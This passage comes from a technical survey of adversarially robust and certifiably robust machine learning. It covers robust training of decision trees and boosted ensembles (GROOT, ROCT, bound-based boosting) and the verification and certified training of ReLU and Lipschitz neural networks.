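| Threshold | Correct, clean | Correct, worst case | Gini score, clean | Gini score, worst case |
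|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.34 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A robust algorithm picks 0.34 because it compares the worst-case scores instead of the clean scores, which would lead an ordinary algorithm to pick 0.50. Choosing 0.34 gives one fewer correct answer on clean data and one more under attack.

The same shift occurs in models trained on real data. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to tell 2s from 6s in MNIST, where more than 80% of the pixels are either 0 or 1. With ordinary training, almost all the thresholds were very close to 0 or 1, so a slight change to a pixel could move it across one. After robust training with ε = 0.3, most thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7, so a change of up to 0.3 couldn't move a pixel of 0 or 1 across them.

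### Scoring each split by its worst case

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general training method. For each candidate threshold, they find the training points within ε of it and look for the assignment of those points to the two sides that makes the split least useful. With k such points there are 2^k assignments, far too many to check at every threshold. For boosted trees they therefore check only four: leave every point where it is, move them all left, move them all right, or move each to the opposite side. This takes constant time per threshold, and they added the method to XGBoost, a widely used boosting program.

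Chen and colleagues measured robustness by the average size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes a prediction. For 1,000 boosted trees that distinguish 2s from 6s, robust training with ε = 0.3 raised the exact average from 0.064 to 0.315, while clean accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.7%. On the five two-class datasets where an exact solver could finish, robust training increased the average by a factor of 1.2 to 4.9.

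The average perturbation needed to fool a model is a poor guide to how many of its predictions are safe at a given radius, though. On all ten digits, an attack needed an average perturbation of 0.373 to fool the robust trees, which is larger than ε = 0.3. But when Andriushchenko and Hein checked the same model with an exact solver, its certified accuracy at that radius was only 68.8%, against a clean accuracy of 98.0%.

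Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replaced the four cases with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, uses the fact that a split is least useful when both sides contain the same mix of classes. Suppose a threshold leaves 20 legitimate emails on each side. Five spam emails are firmly on the left, 15 are firmly on the right, and 30 more are just to the right of the threshold, where a spammer can move them across. Each side has half of the legitimate emails, so in the worst case each side also has half of the 50 spam emails, which happens when the attacker moves 20 of the 30 to the left. This gives a Gini score of 0.494. The four-case rule covers only moving none or all of the 30, which gives a worst score of 0.473.

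The general formula works in the same way. Let L₀ and L₁ be the numbers of points of each class that are firmly on the left, N₀ and N₁ the class totals, and y and x the numbers of movable points that the attacker places on the left. The worst case satisfies

(L₀ + y)/N₀ = (L₁ + x)/N₁,

provided there are enough movable points. GROOT picks the solution closest to the original positions and rounds it to whole numbers. It tests thresholds at every data value x and also at x − ε and x + ε, where a point starts or stops being movable. Training time grows as n log n in the number of training points n, as it does for an ordinary tree.

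GROOT also lets the user set a separate perturbation limit for each feature, allow changes in only one direction, or assume that only one class attacks. The last option suits spam and fraud detection, where legitimate users have no reason to disguise themselves. The setting ρ is the share of movable points that the attacker moves, and lowering it favours clean accuracy.

Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth 4 on 14 two-class datasets at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Certified accuracy averaged 76.9% for GROOT, 74.9% for the four-case rule and 55.9% for ordinary trees. TREANT, an earlier method that fits each split with a numerical solver, reached 76.6% but took about a hundred times as long to train as GROOT.

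### Boosting on a proven bound

In a boosted ensemble, crossing a split that looks safe by itself may still change the sign of the total score, F(x). Andriushchenko and Hein therefore train each new tree on the worst-case score of the whole ensemble. Let y be +1 for a borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. Ordinary boosting reduces the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−yF(x)) over the training points. Andriushchenko and Hein replace yF(x) with its lowest value over all inputs within ε of x, which they can compute exactly for stumps.

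Once a new stump's feature and threshold are fixed, training only has to find its two leaf values. For any fixed perturbation, the score is linear in these values. The lowest score over all perturbations is therefore a minimum of linear functions, which is concave, and applying the exponential loss to it gives a convex function. Any local minimum of this loss is therefore also a global minimum, so the search for the best leaf values can't get stuck at a worse solution.

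Take the six borrowers again, with a threshold of 0.50 and leaf values −v and +v. An attacker can put the borrowers at 0.48 and 0.52 into the wrong leaf, so the robust loss is

4e^(−v) + 2e^v.

With a threshold of 0.50, the lowest robust loss is 5.66, at v = 0.35. With a threshold of 0.34, the best leaf values are −1 and +0.55, and the robust loss is 4.20. (Andriushchenko and Hein cap leaf values at an absolute value of about 1, because the best value for a leaf with only one class would otherwise be infinite.) Minimising the robust loss therefore selects 0.34, whereas minimising the ordinary loss selects 0.50, where that loss is 2.21 with leaf values of −1 and +1.

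The set of points that can cross a threshold changes only at distance ε from a training point, so the method tests thresholds just outside x − ε and x + ε. The borrower at 0.20 can rise to 0.30, and the one at 0.48 can fall to 0.38. Every threshold between 0.30 and 0.38 has the same loss, and the method picks the middle one, 0.34.

The exact worst-case score is too slow to compute for deeper trees, so Andriushchenko and Hein train on the tree-by-tree sum instead. This lets them store the combined contribution of all earlier trees as one number per training point. The method grows the new tree one split at a time and counts a point on both sides of a split if an allowed perturbation could put it on either side.

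Such a tree may contain splits that raise the bound on the robust loss, because each split reduces the loss in its own branch, but the loss for a training point that can reach several branches is set by the worst of them. After growing the tree, the method prunes it from the leaves upwards, using the bound for the whole tree. This guarantees that every added tree lowers the bound on the robust training loss. However, training time grows with n² in the worst case, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

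Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks*, extended bound-based training to models that predict a number, such as a price, instead of a class. They derived a formula for an upper bound on the robust loss that takes constant time to evaluate and works with any differentiable loss. On 19 regression datasets at a radius of 0.05, their ensembles were up to 44% more robust than the best earlier method and up to 113% more robust than ordinary XGBoost. These maximum gains can't be compared with certified accuracies, because regression models don't predict classes and the paper uses adapted regression error measures instead.

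### Why adversarial training does worse for boosted trees

Adversarial training uses perturbed inputs from an attack as training data. In their 2019 comparison, Andriushchenko and Hein attacked the current ensemble in every boosting round and trained the next tree on equal numbers of clean and perturbed points. On all eight of their two-class tasks, the resulting ensembles had lower certified accuracy than those trained on the bound. The table shows four of these tasks, with trees of depth 4. Each cell gives the clean accuracy and then the certified accuracy from an exact solver, both in percent.

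| Task | ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four-case rule | Bound-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | 0.3 | 99.9 / 9.3 | 98.7 / 91.0 | 99.7 / 97.1 | 99.8 / 98.7 |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.3 | 99.6 / 10.4 | 97.7 / 84.9 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
| Sandals vs sneakers | 0.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 | 94.5 / 85.9 | 96.9 / 86.8 | 96.4 / 92.0 |
| Speed signs, 30 vs 70 | 8/255 | 85.8 / 68.6 | 83.8 / 73.3 | 88.5 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 79.1 |

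Adversarial training also had the lowest clean accuracy on all four tasks, so it did not trade certified accuracy for clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Hein explain the result by the direction of the two bounds. The loss that an attack finds is a lower bound on the robust loss, so reducing it doesn't guarantee that the robust loss falls. Reducing an upper bound limits how high the robust loss can be, and for trees this bound is close to the true value and quick to compute. Their stumps allow a direct test, because they can also be trained on the exact robust loss. On 2s and 6s, stumps trained on the stump-by-stump bound had a certified accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 90.8% for those trained on the exact loss. Over all eight tasks, training on the bound took about a quarter of the time.

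The main problem is probably the timing of the attack rather than its strength. For the adversarially trained ensembles in the table, a slightly longer version of the same attack gave robust accuracies within two percentage points of the exact ones. But the attack finds the worst perturbation for the existing ensemble, and the next tree can then create a new weakness. Suppose the attack raises a feature from 0.48 to 0.58. The new tree is trained on only these two values, and both fall on the same side of a split at 0.40, but lowering the original value by 0.08 crosses it. The bound covers every perturbation within ε, including those that exploit the new tree.

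Chen and colleagues also point out that boosting never revises earlier trees, so fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the final ensemble, however good the later training examples are. They suggest this may be why the hardening method of Kantchelian and colleagues, which trained on attacks that change few features, improved robustness under the ℓ0 norm but reduced it under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Neural networks don't have this problem, because each training step can adjust the whole network, but they lack a bound that is tight and takes little compute. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best certified training methods for networks rely on interval bounds even though these are relatively loose. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best certifiable networks still have a worse trade-off between robustness and accuracy than adversarially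 trained ones, whose robustness is hard to prove. For boosted trees, bound-based training gave better robustness and accuracy in the table above.

### Counting errors across the whole tree

When GROOT splits a node, it sends each movable training point to one side only. A real attacker can choose the side separately for each input, so the same point may reach several leaves of the finished tree. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, proved that minimising the worst-case Gini impurity therefore minimises only a lower bound on the tree's worst-case squared error. In some of their runs, further splits by GROOT or by Chen and colleagues' rule increased the worst-case error on the training data.

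Their own method directly counts the training points that an attacker can get misclassified. For each point, it tracks how many reachable leaves have the wrong label. If a point can already reach a wrong leaf in another branch, the current split can't prevent that error, so the point doesn't affect the choice of split. For each candidate threshold, the method tries all four ways of labelling the two new leaves, and it splits only if the total number of errors falls. It updates the counts as it moves from one threshold to the next, which keeps the training time at n log n.

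Checking the leaf boxes certifies any single tree exactly, including one trained with GROOT. Guo and colleagues call their own trees "provably robust" and GROOT's not, but that distinction refers to the training objective.

They compared single trees on 18 two-class tasks, with features scaled to [−1, 1] and radii between 0.01 and 0.4. The radius of 0.4, used for MNIST, equals 0.2 on pixels scaled to [0, 1]. Accuracy under the worst-case perturbation averaged 78.0% for their trees, 75.0% for single trees trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method, 72.3% for GROOT, 65.3% for the rule of Chen and colleagues and 29.2% for ordinary trees.

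Guo and colleagues also combined their trees into a boosted ensemble, which raised the average to 79.2%. The ensemble's main advantage is speed. It trained about ten times faster than Andriushchenko and Hein's boosting method, which did not finish within 12 hours on three tasks with 3,072 features. On the other 15 tasks, the new ensemble was significantly better on six and worse on two.

All these methods are greedy, choosing one split at a time and never reconsidering it. They can fail completely when no single split helps. Suppose one class contains the points whose two features are both high or both low, and the other class contains the points with one high and one low. Any first split leaves an even mix of classes on both sides, although two levels of splits would separate them perfectly. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, showed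 that GROOT and TREANT find no useful split on such data at ε = 0.1. Their method, ROCT, finds the best tree because it chooses all the splits together.

ROCT gives the whole training problem to a general-purpose solver. Robust training normally requires a search for the worst perturbation for every candidate model. For a single tree, this search reduces to a simple condition: a point counts as an error if any leaf it can reach when perturbed has the wrong label. The solver's variables record the feature and threshold at each node, the label of each leaf, and whether each training point can go left, right or both ways. The solver looks for the values that give the fewest errors. With enough time, it finds the best robust tree of a given depth for the training data and proves that no better one exists.

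Vos and Verwer tested six versions of ROCT against GROOT and TREANT on eight datasets, with three radii per dataset and 30 minutes of training. One version, which starts from GROOT's tree and tries to improve it, had the highest average certified accuracy of the eight methods, at 73.5%, while the lowest average was 69.2%.

The solver's results also show how much accuracy GROOT loses by building trees greedily. When the solver could prove that a tree was optimal, GROOT's accuracy on the training data under attack was usually within 5% of the optimum, and in the worst case about 13% below it. GROOT isn't guaranteed to come this close on other datasets, as the two-feature example shows.

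### Choosing a model and its settings

A single tree is easy to read and fast to certify. An ensemble may certify more inputs, but the gain varies widely. In tests by Guo and colleagues, boosting raised accuracy under attack from 89.5% to 94.4% for 2s and 6s but lowered it from 66.7% to 66.4% on the diabetes dataset. It therefore makes sense to train a robust single tree first, then check whether an ensemble improves on it enough to justify the harder verification.

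The choice of ensemble also affects how long tuning takes, because each candidate model must be trained and verified. Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six datasets, using an exact solver for verification. Random forests built with GROOT or the rule of Chen and colleagues trained within seconds but took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. The boosted stumps of Andriushchenko and Hein were about ten times faster to verify than to train, but training them on a fraud dataset took 2,823 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a GROOT forest. Forests are therefore the faster choice when a small validation sample is enough, while boosted stumps become more attractive when the final model has to be verified on many inputs.

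Some extra depth usually helps, since robust splits carry less information than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues needed deeper trees on some datasets to match the accuracy of ordinary ensembles. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, boosted trees of depth 4 had higher certified accuracy than trees of depth 2 on all eight two-class tasks, but increasing the depth to 8 improved it further on only some of them. On one pair of traffic signs, certified accuracy rose from 92.2% at depth 2 to 95.3% at depth 4, then fell to 89.4% at depth 8. Greater depth can also loosen the fast bound. With trees of up to 30 levels on all ten MNIST digits, the fast bound certified 84.2% of the test images, compared with 87.5% for the exact solver.

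The training radius can differ from the radius in the final guarantee. A larger training radius generally lowers clean accuracy. Vos and Verwer show that on a dataset of blood donors, no classifier can beat one that always predicts the majority class once the radius is large enough. Gerlach and colleagues kept the test radius fixed and tuned the training radius together with settings such as tree depth, aiming for both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy. They found that ordinary forests tuned this way could compete with robustly trained ones on some datasets, which makes them a useful baseline.

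Searching for the optimal tree is realistic only for small problems. Vos and Verwer recommend ROCT for up to a few thousand records and tens of features, and on most of their datasets they could prove optimality only up to depth 2. On the larger tasks of Guo and colleagues, ROCT averaged 73.4%, below the 78.0% of their greedy method. ROCT was limited to 30 minutes and four levels, while the greedy trees could grow to any depth, so this result doesn't show that greedy search is better in principle. A greedy method is still the practical choice for data of that size. On a small table, GROOT can supply a first tree within seconds, and the solver can spend the remaining time trying to improve it.

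## Certifying and training neural networks when every feature may change a little

Verifying a ReLU network, like verifying an ensemble of deep trees, requires choosing between a fast but loose bound and a slow exact search. Training differs more, because networks lack a bound that is both tight and fast to compute. The best current methods train networks on a mixture of attacks and loose bounds, then use a slow verifier to prove robustness. Every radius below is in the ℓ∞ norm unless otherwise stated.

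### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, layer by layer. It starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for each input feature. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the rule for one layer in terms of each interval's centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. If the layer multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds b, the new centres and radii are

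μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values allow every incoming unit to move in whichever direction changes the result most. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so IBP simply applies it to both limits. IBP certifies a correct prediction if the correct class's score minus each other class's score has a positive lower limit.

As an example, suppose a network has a single input, x = 0.6, which may change by up to ε = 0.1, so x can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. Its two hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.4) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). The sign of the output, h₁ − h₂, gives the class.

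| | Value at x = 0.5 | Value at x = 0.7 | IBP interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| h₁ − h₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

The true output is always 0.1, because both units rise by the same amount as x rises. IBP still can't certify the prediction, because its interval for the output extends down to −0.1. It gets that lower bound by subtracting the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁, even though h₁ is lowest at x = 0.5 and h₂ is highest at x = 0.7. IBP treats the two units as if an attacker could control them independently. The stump-by-stump sum for trees goes wrong in the same way. In a network the error also grows with depth, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

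### Linear bounds and splitting

Linear relaxation avoids this mistake by recording how each unit depends on the units before it. Each unit gets two linear expressions, one never above its value and one never below it. The verifier substitutes these expressions backwards from the output to the input, and only then inserts the limits on x. In the example, both hidden units are positive or zero over the whole range, so h₁ = x − 0.4 and h₂ = x − 0.5. The x terms cancel, leaving exactly 0.1.

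The calculation loses precision when a ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input z can be negative or positive within the allowed range, because no single straight line matches a function with a bend in it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compares CROWN, a widely used linear relaxation, with several others. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper limits on z. From below, it uses the line 0 if −l ≥ u and the line z otherwise.

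Suppose the same network adds 0.05 to its output and ε rises to 0.3, so that x runs from 0.3 to 0.9. The true output is never below 0.05, but both ReLUs are now unstable. CROWN uses the bounds h₁ ≥ x − 0.4 and h₂ ≤ ⅔(x − 0.3), which give a lower bound of x/3 − 0.15 on the output. This bound is −0.05 at x = 0.3, so CROWN can't certify the input.

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. Here the best slope for h₁ is ⅔, which raises the bound to −0.017, but the bound is still negative.

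Branch and bound splits the problem at the point where a ReLU switches on, which for h₁ is x = 0.4. Below 0.4, both units are zero, so the output is exactly 0.05. Above 0.4, h₁ equals x − 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.8(x − 0.4), so the output is at least 0.05. The output is positive in both parts, which proves the prediction robust.

| Method | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|
| IBP | −0.35 |
| CROWN | −0.05 |
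| α-CROWN | −0.017 |
| CROWN after one split | 0.05 |
| True minimum | 0.05 |

If a part stays undecided, the verifier splits it again. Each unstable ReLU has two cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ parts. The verifier α,β-CROWN makes this search practical for many networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it came first among 13 tools. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), its main innovation is to build the condition from each split (z ≥ 0 or z < 0) directly into the bound, using extra variables β. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of parts at once, so the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each part.

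The tool can also split the input range into smaller parts, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes for control problems. This works better for networks with a few inputs than for image classifiers with thousands.

### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard because a network, like a tree ensemble, can encode a 3-SAT formula. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test networks that encode such formulas, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable.

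One hidden unit can represent a clause. For "a or not b or c", the unit ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true, as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. If the output y₁ is 1 minus the sum of the units for all the clauses, it equals 1 only if every clause is true.

Fractional inputs could give y₁ ≥ 1 even when the formula has no solution, so another output, y₂, detects them. It is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x, and each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Proving that no input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then the same as proving that the formula has no solution. A formula with v variables and m clauses needs only one hidden layer with m + 2v units, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks.

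The contest used 50 formulas with solutions and 50 without. Since the right answers were known in advance, these networks also show whether a verifier makes mistakes.

### Time limits and rounding errors

A time limit can change which of two networks looks better. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks that Kaulen trained on CIFAR-10 for ε = 2/255. The networks have the same layers, but one is wider. α,β-CROWN checked both on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

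| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The wide network may be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. A faster verifier or a longer time limit could reverse the ranking without any change to either network. Any comparison should therefore report the undecided share alongside certified accuracy.

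Rounding errors can make a certificate false, even one from a complete verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) credits Jia and Rinard with first showing this. They searched for inputs that lie almost exactly ε from the decision boundary, where a tiny rounding error in the network can change the class. Some verifiers account for rounding in the network, but a paper that doesn't mention it probably assumes exact arithmetic.

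The contest had to change its rules for this reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the altered input to stay within the limits, with no tolerance. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by at most 0.0001 still earned points, but it could no longer invalidate another tool's proof.

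Ordinary programming errors can also make a certificate wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, the fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times, and Agate, an early prototype, 955 times. Attacking a sample of certified inputs is therefore worthwhile, because even one success exposes an error.

### Training between an attack and a bound

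Computing a network's worst-case loss when each feature may change by up to ε is as hard as exact verification, so training uses a lower bound on that loss from an attack, an upper bound from interval bound propagation (IBP), or a mixture of the two.

With two classes, let z be the correct class's score minus the other's. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which falls as z grows. Adversarial training computes this loss at the attacked input. IBP training computes it from the guaranteed lower limit on z, so the loss falls only when that limit rises. Because the intervals are very wide early in training, the schedules described by Kaulen and colleagues start with a small ε and raise it over many passes through the data, hundreds in the original method. The resulting networks are easy to certify but lose a lot of clean accuracy, because training must make a loose bound positive as well as make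 the network robust.

SABR computes IBP bounds over a box that is smaller than the permitted region and surrounds a point found by an adversarial attack. It shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside that region. The smaller box gives narrower intervals and a lower loss, but it leaves out some of the perturbations that the final certificate must cover.

MTL-IBP keeps the full box and takes a weighted sum of the two losses,

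α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss).

We can compare the losses on the earlier example, where x ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and the true output is 0.1. Suppose the attack ends at x = 0.5 and SABR uses a box of radius 0.02, from 0.50 to 0.54.

| Method | Margin used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| SABR | 0.06 | 0.664 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.694 |
| IBP | −0.10 | 0.744 |

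The true worst-case loss here is 0.644. SABR and MTL-IBP come closer to it than IBP does, but neither guarantees an upper bound on it in general. This doesn't affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a separate verifier checks the trained network over the full radius.

In practice, α is often far below 0.5. Melis and colleagues varied it between 0.0005 and 0.05 in their method, which also adds an IBP loss to an attack-based term. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the IBP term became too weak to keep the network verifiable. A small α can therefore be enough, but for anyone who needs proofs, setting it too low is worse than setting it too high.

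### Robust networks that nobody can certify

Two newer methods add distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and the aim is to transfer some of its accuracy to a student that a verifier can check.

CC-DIST, the method in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares the values that enter the last layers of the teacher and student networks. For each student value, it computes an interval by mixing the value at an attacked input with the IBP limits. It then penalises the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the interval. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and the teacher's value is 0.3, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. CC-DIST adds this penalty to the CC-IBP loss, which resembles MTL-IBP but mixes the margins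 before computing the loss instead of mixing two losses.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes less. It keeps the IBP loss of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the clean image. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas a teacher that assigns 90% to one class and 10% to another sets a finite target margin of log 9 ≈ 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes training smoother.

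Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST using the same teachers. AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy, while CC-DIST had higher clean accuracy. However, CC-DIST did worse in this comparison than in its own paper, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

The table compares the teachers with their AD-CERT students on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. "Under attack" means empirical robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

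| Data set | ε | Teacher, clean | Teacher, under attack | Student, clean | Student, under attack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
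| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The teachers are more accurate than the students in every row, and they also resist attack better in four of the five rows. But when Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the first ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it certified none of them.

Ten images are a small sample. If a teacher's true certified accuracy were 20%, ten random images would all fail certification about 11% of the time. But the outcome was the same for all five teachers, which fits the CC-DIST paper's report that such networks are hard to certify.

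The teachers may be robust even when a proof fails. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The new network is as robust as the old one but harder to verify. Certified accuracy therefore depends on how a network computes its answers as well as how robust those answers are. A low figure for an adversarially trained network means that its robustness is unproven, while the student gives up some clean accuracy so that its robustness can be proved.

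### Why looser bounds train better networks

Jovanović and colleagues found that a tighter bound was a worse training target, even though it is closer to the true worst-case loss. They trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations at ε = 0.3, and certified each result with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they took an ordinary network and computed the area under each relaxation's curve of certified accuracy against radius. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

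| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

The other three relaxations are between IBP and CROWN in both method and tightness. hBox uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs, CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for every layer except the last, and DeepZ bounds each unstable ReLU by two parallel lines.

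hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so the best possible network for IBP would score at least as well under hBox. With a perfect training procedure, hBox could therefore never do worse than IBP. Its worse results must come from gradient-based training, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for them, discontinuity and sensitivity.

A discontinuous bound can jump when a weight changes by a tiny amount. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and a network with a single weight w outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1. The true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses the lower line 0 and gets the correct bound, 1. When w is slightly positive, CROWN switches to the line x + w and its bound drops to about 0, while IBP still gives 1. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect the drop, so a training step can land in a much worse region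 and training can fail to recover.

Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. CROWN's upper line has the slope u/(u − l), where u and l depend on the weights, and each further layer multiplies and adds such fractions. If the first-layer weights move a distance δ along the gradient, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear in δ, while CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, with degree at most 60,000 for two hidden layers of 100 units. Such ratios tend to have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

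The table fits this account, since IBP is the only relaxation without either defect, but the five relaxations differ in many ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues found stronger evidence for the role of discontinuity in a more controlled experiment, where they widened the IBP intervals and added varying numbers of jumps while keeping tightness roughly the same. At one setting, the version with the fewest jumps reached an average certified accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 57.0% for the version with the most. A version without jumps reached 80.0%, although its bound was strictly looser than both. Discontinuity can therefore substantially reduce certified accuracy, but a few jumps may matter less than a gain in tightness.

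Repairing the tight relaxations was difficult. Removing the jumps from CROWN made it looser, for example, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP. Later, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) changed the training procedure instead, smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise to even out jumps and sharp bends. With this change, tight relaxations outperformed the leading methods of the time in many settings on the same network architecture. This supports the view that tight bounds fail because they are hard to optimise.

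Boosted trees largely avoid the conflict, because their simple tree-by-tree bound becomes nearly exact during training.

### Lipschitz networks for the ℓ∞ norm

Another approach builds the guarantee into the network, so that certification needs no search. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm and gives the top class a score of 0.7 and the runner-up 0.1. A perturbation of size ε can lower the top score and raise the runner-up's score by at most ε each, so the prediction cannot change for any ε below (0.7 − 0.1)/2 = 0.3. In general, the certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by 2L, which takes a single pass through the network to compute.

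The certificates depend on a correct value of L, because an underestimate inflates every radius. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in the reference program for one type of Lipschitz network. The program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

The obvious way to make L equal to 1 is to limit the absolute values of the weights going into each unit so that they sum to at most 1. Then neither the layers nor ReLU can enlarge a perturbation. However, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that such networks fail at very simple tasks.

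The logical OR of d binary inputs is 1 if any input is 1. Any two different input vectors are an ℓ∞ distance of 1 apart, so some 1-Lipschitz classifier can compute OR with a certified radius of ½. But a unit with a total weight of 1 has to divide that weight among the d inputs. If the shares are equal, switching one input from 0 to 1 changes the unit's output by only 1/d, and giving more weight to one input leaves less for the others. The same restriction applies to extra layers.

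Zhang and colleagues proved that on suitable data of this kind, no such network can achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d) on all the points, whatever its size or activation function. The result covers OR, AND and every other non-constant logical function that doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.0006. The proof doesn't cover MNIST itself, but MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and networks with limited weights do perform badly on it.

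A companion theorem shows that these networks can't closely approximate the maximum of their inputs. On inputs between 0 and 1, their worst-case error is at least ½ − 1/(2d), hardly better than the error of ½ from always answering ½. Yet the maximum is 1-Lipschitz, because it can't change by more than ε if no input does. It also solves the OR problem, since it goes from 0 to 1 as soon as one input does. The second-largest value, the third-largest and so on are also 1-Lipschitz, so Zhang and colleagues built sorting into each unit.

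A SortNet unit shifts its inputs, applies a simple function such as the absolute value, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and takes a weighted sum. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the network stays 1-Lipschitz. An earlier design, the ℓ∞-distance net, is the special case in which only the largest value counts. Two layers of this net can represent any logical function exactly. MaxMin, another earlier design, sorts the values only in pairs and needs a depth proportional to d.

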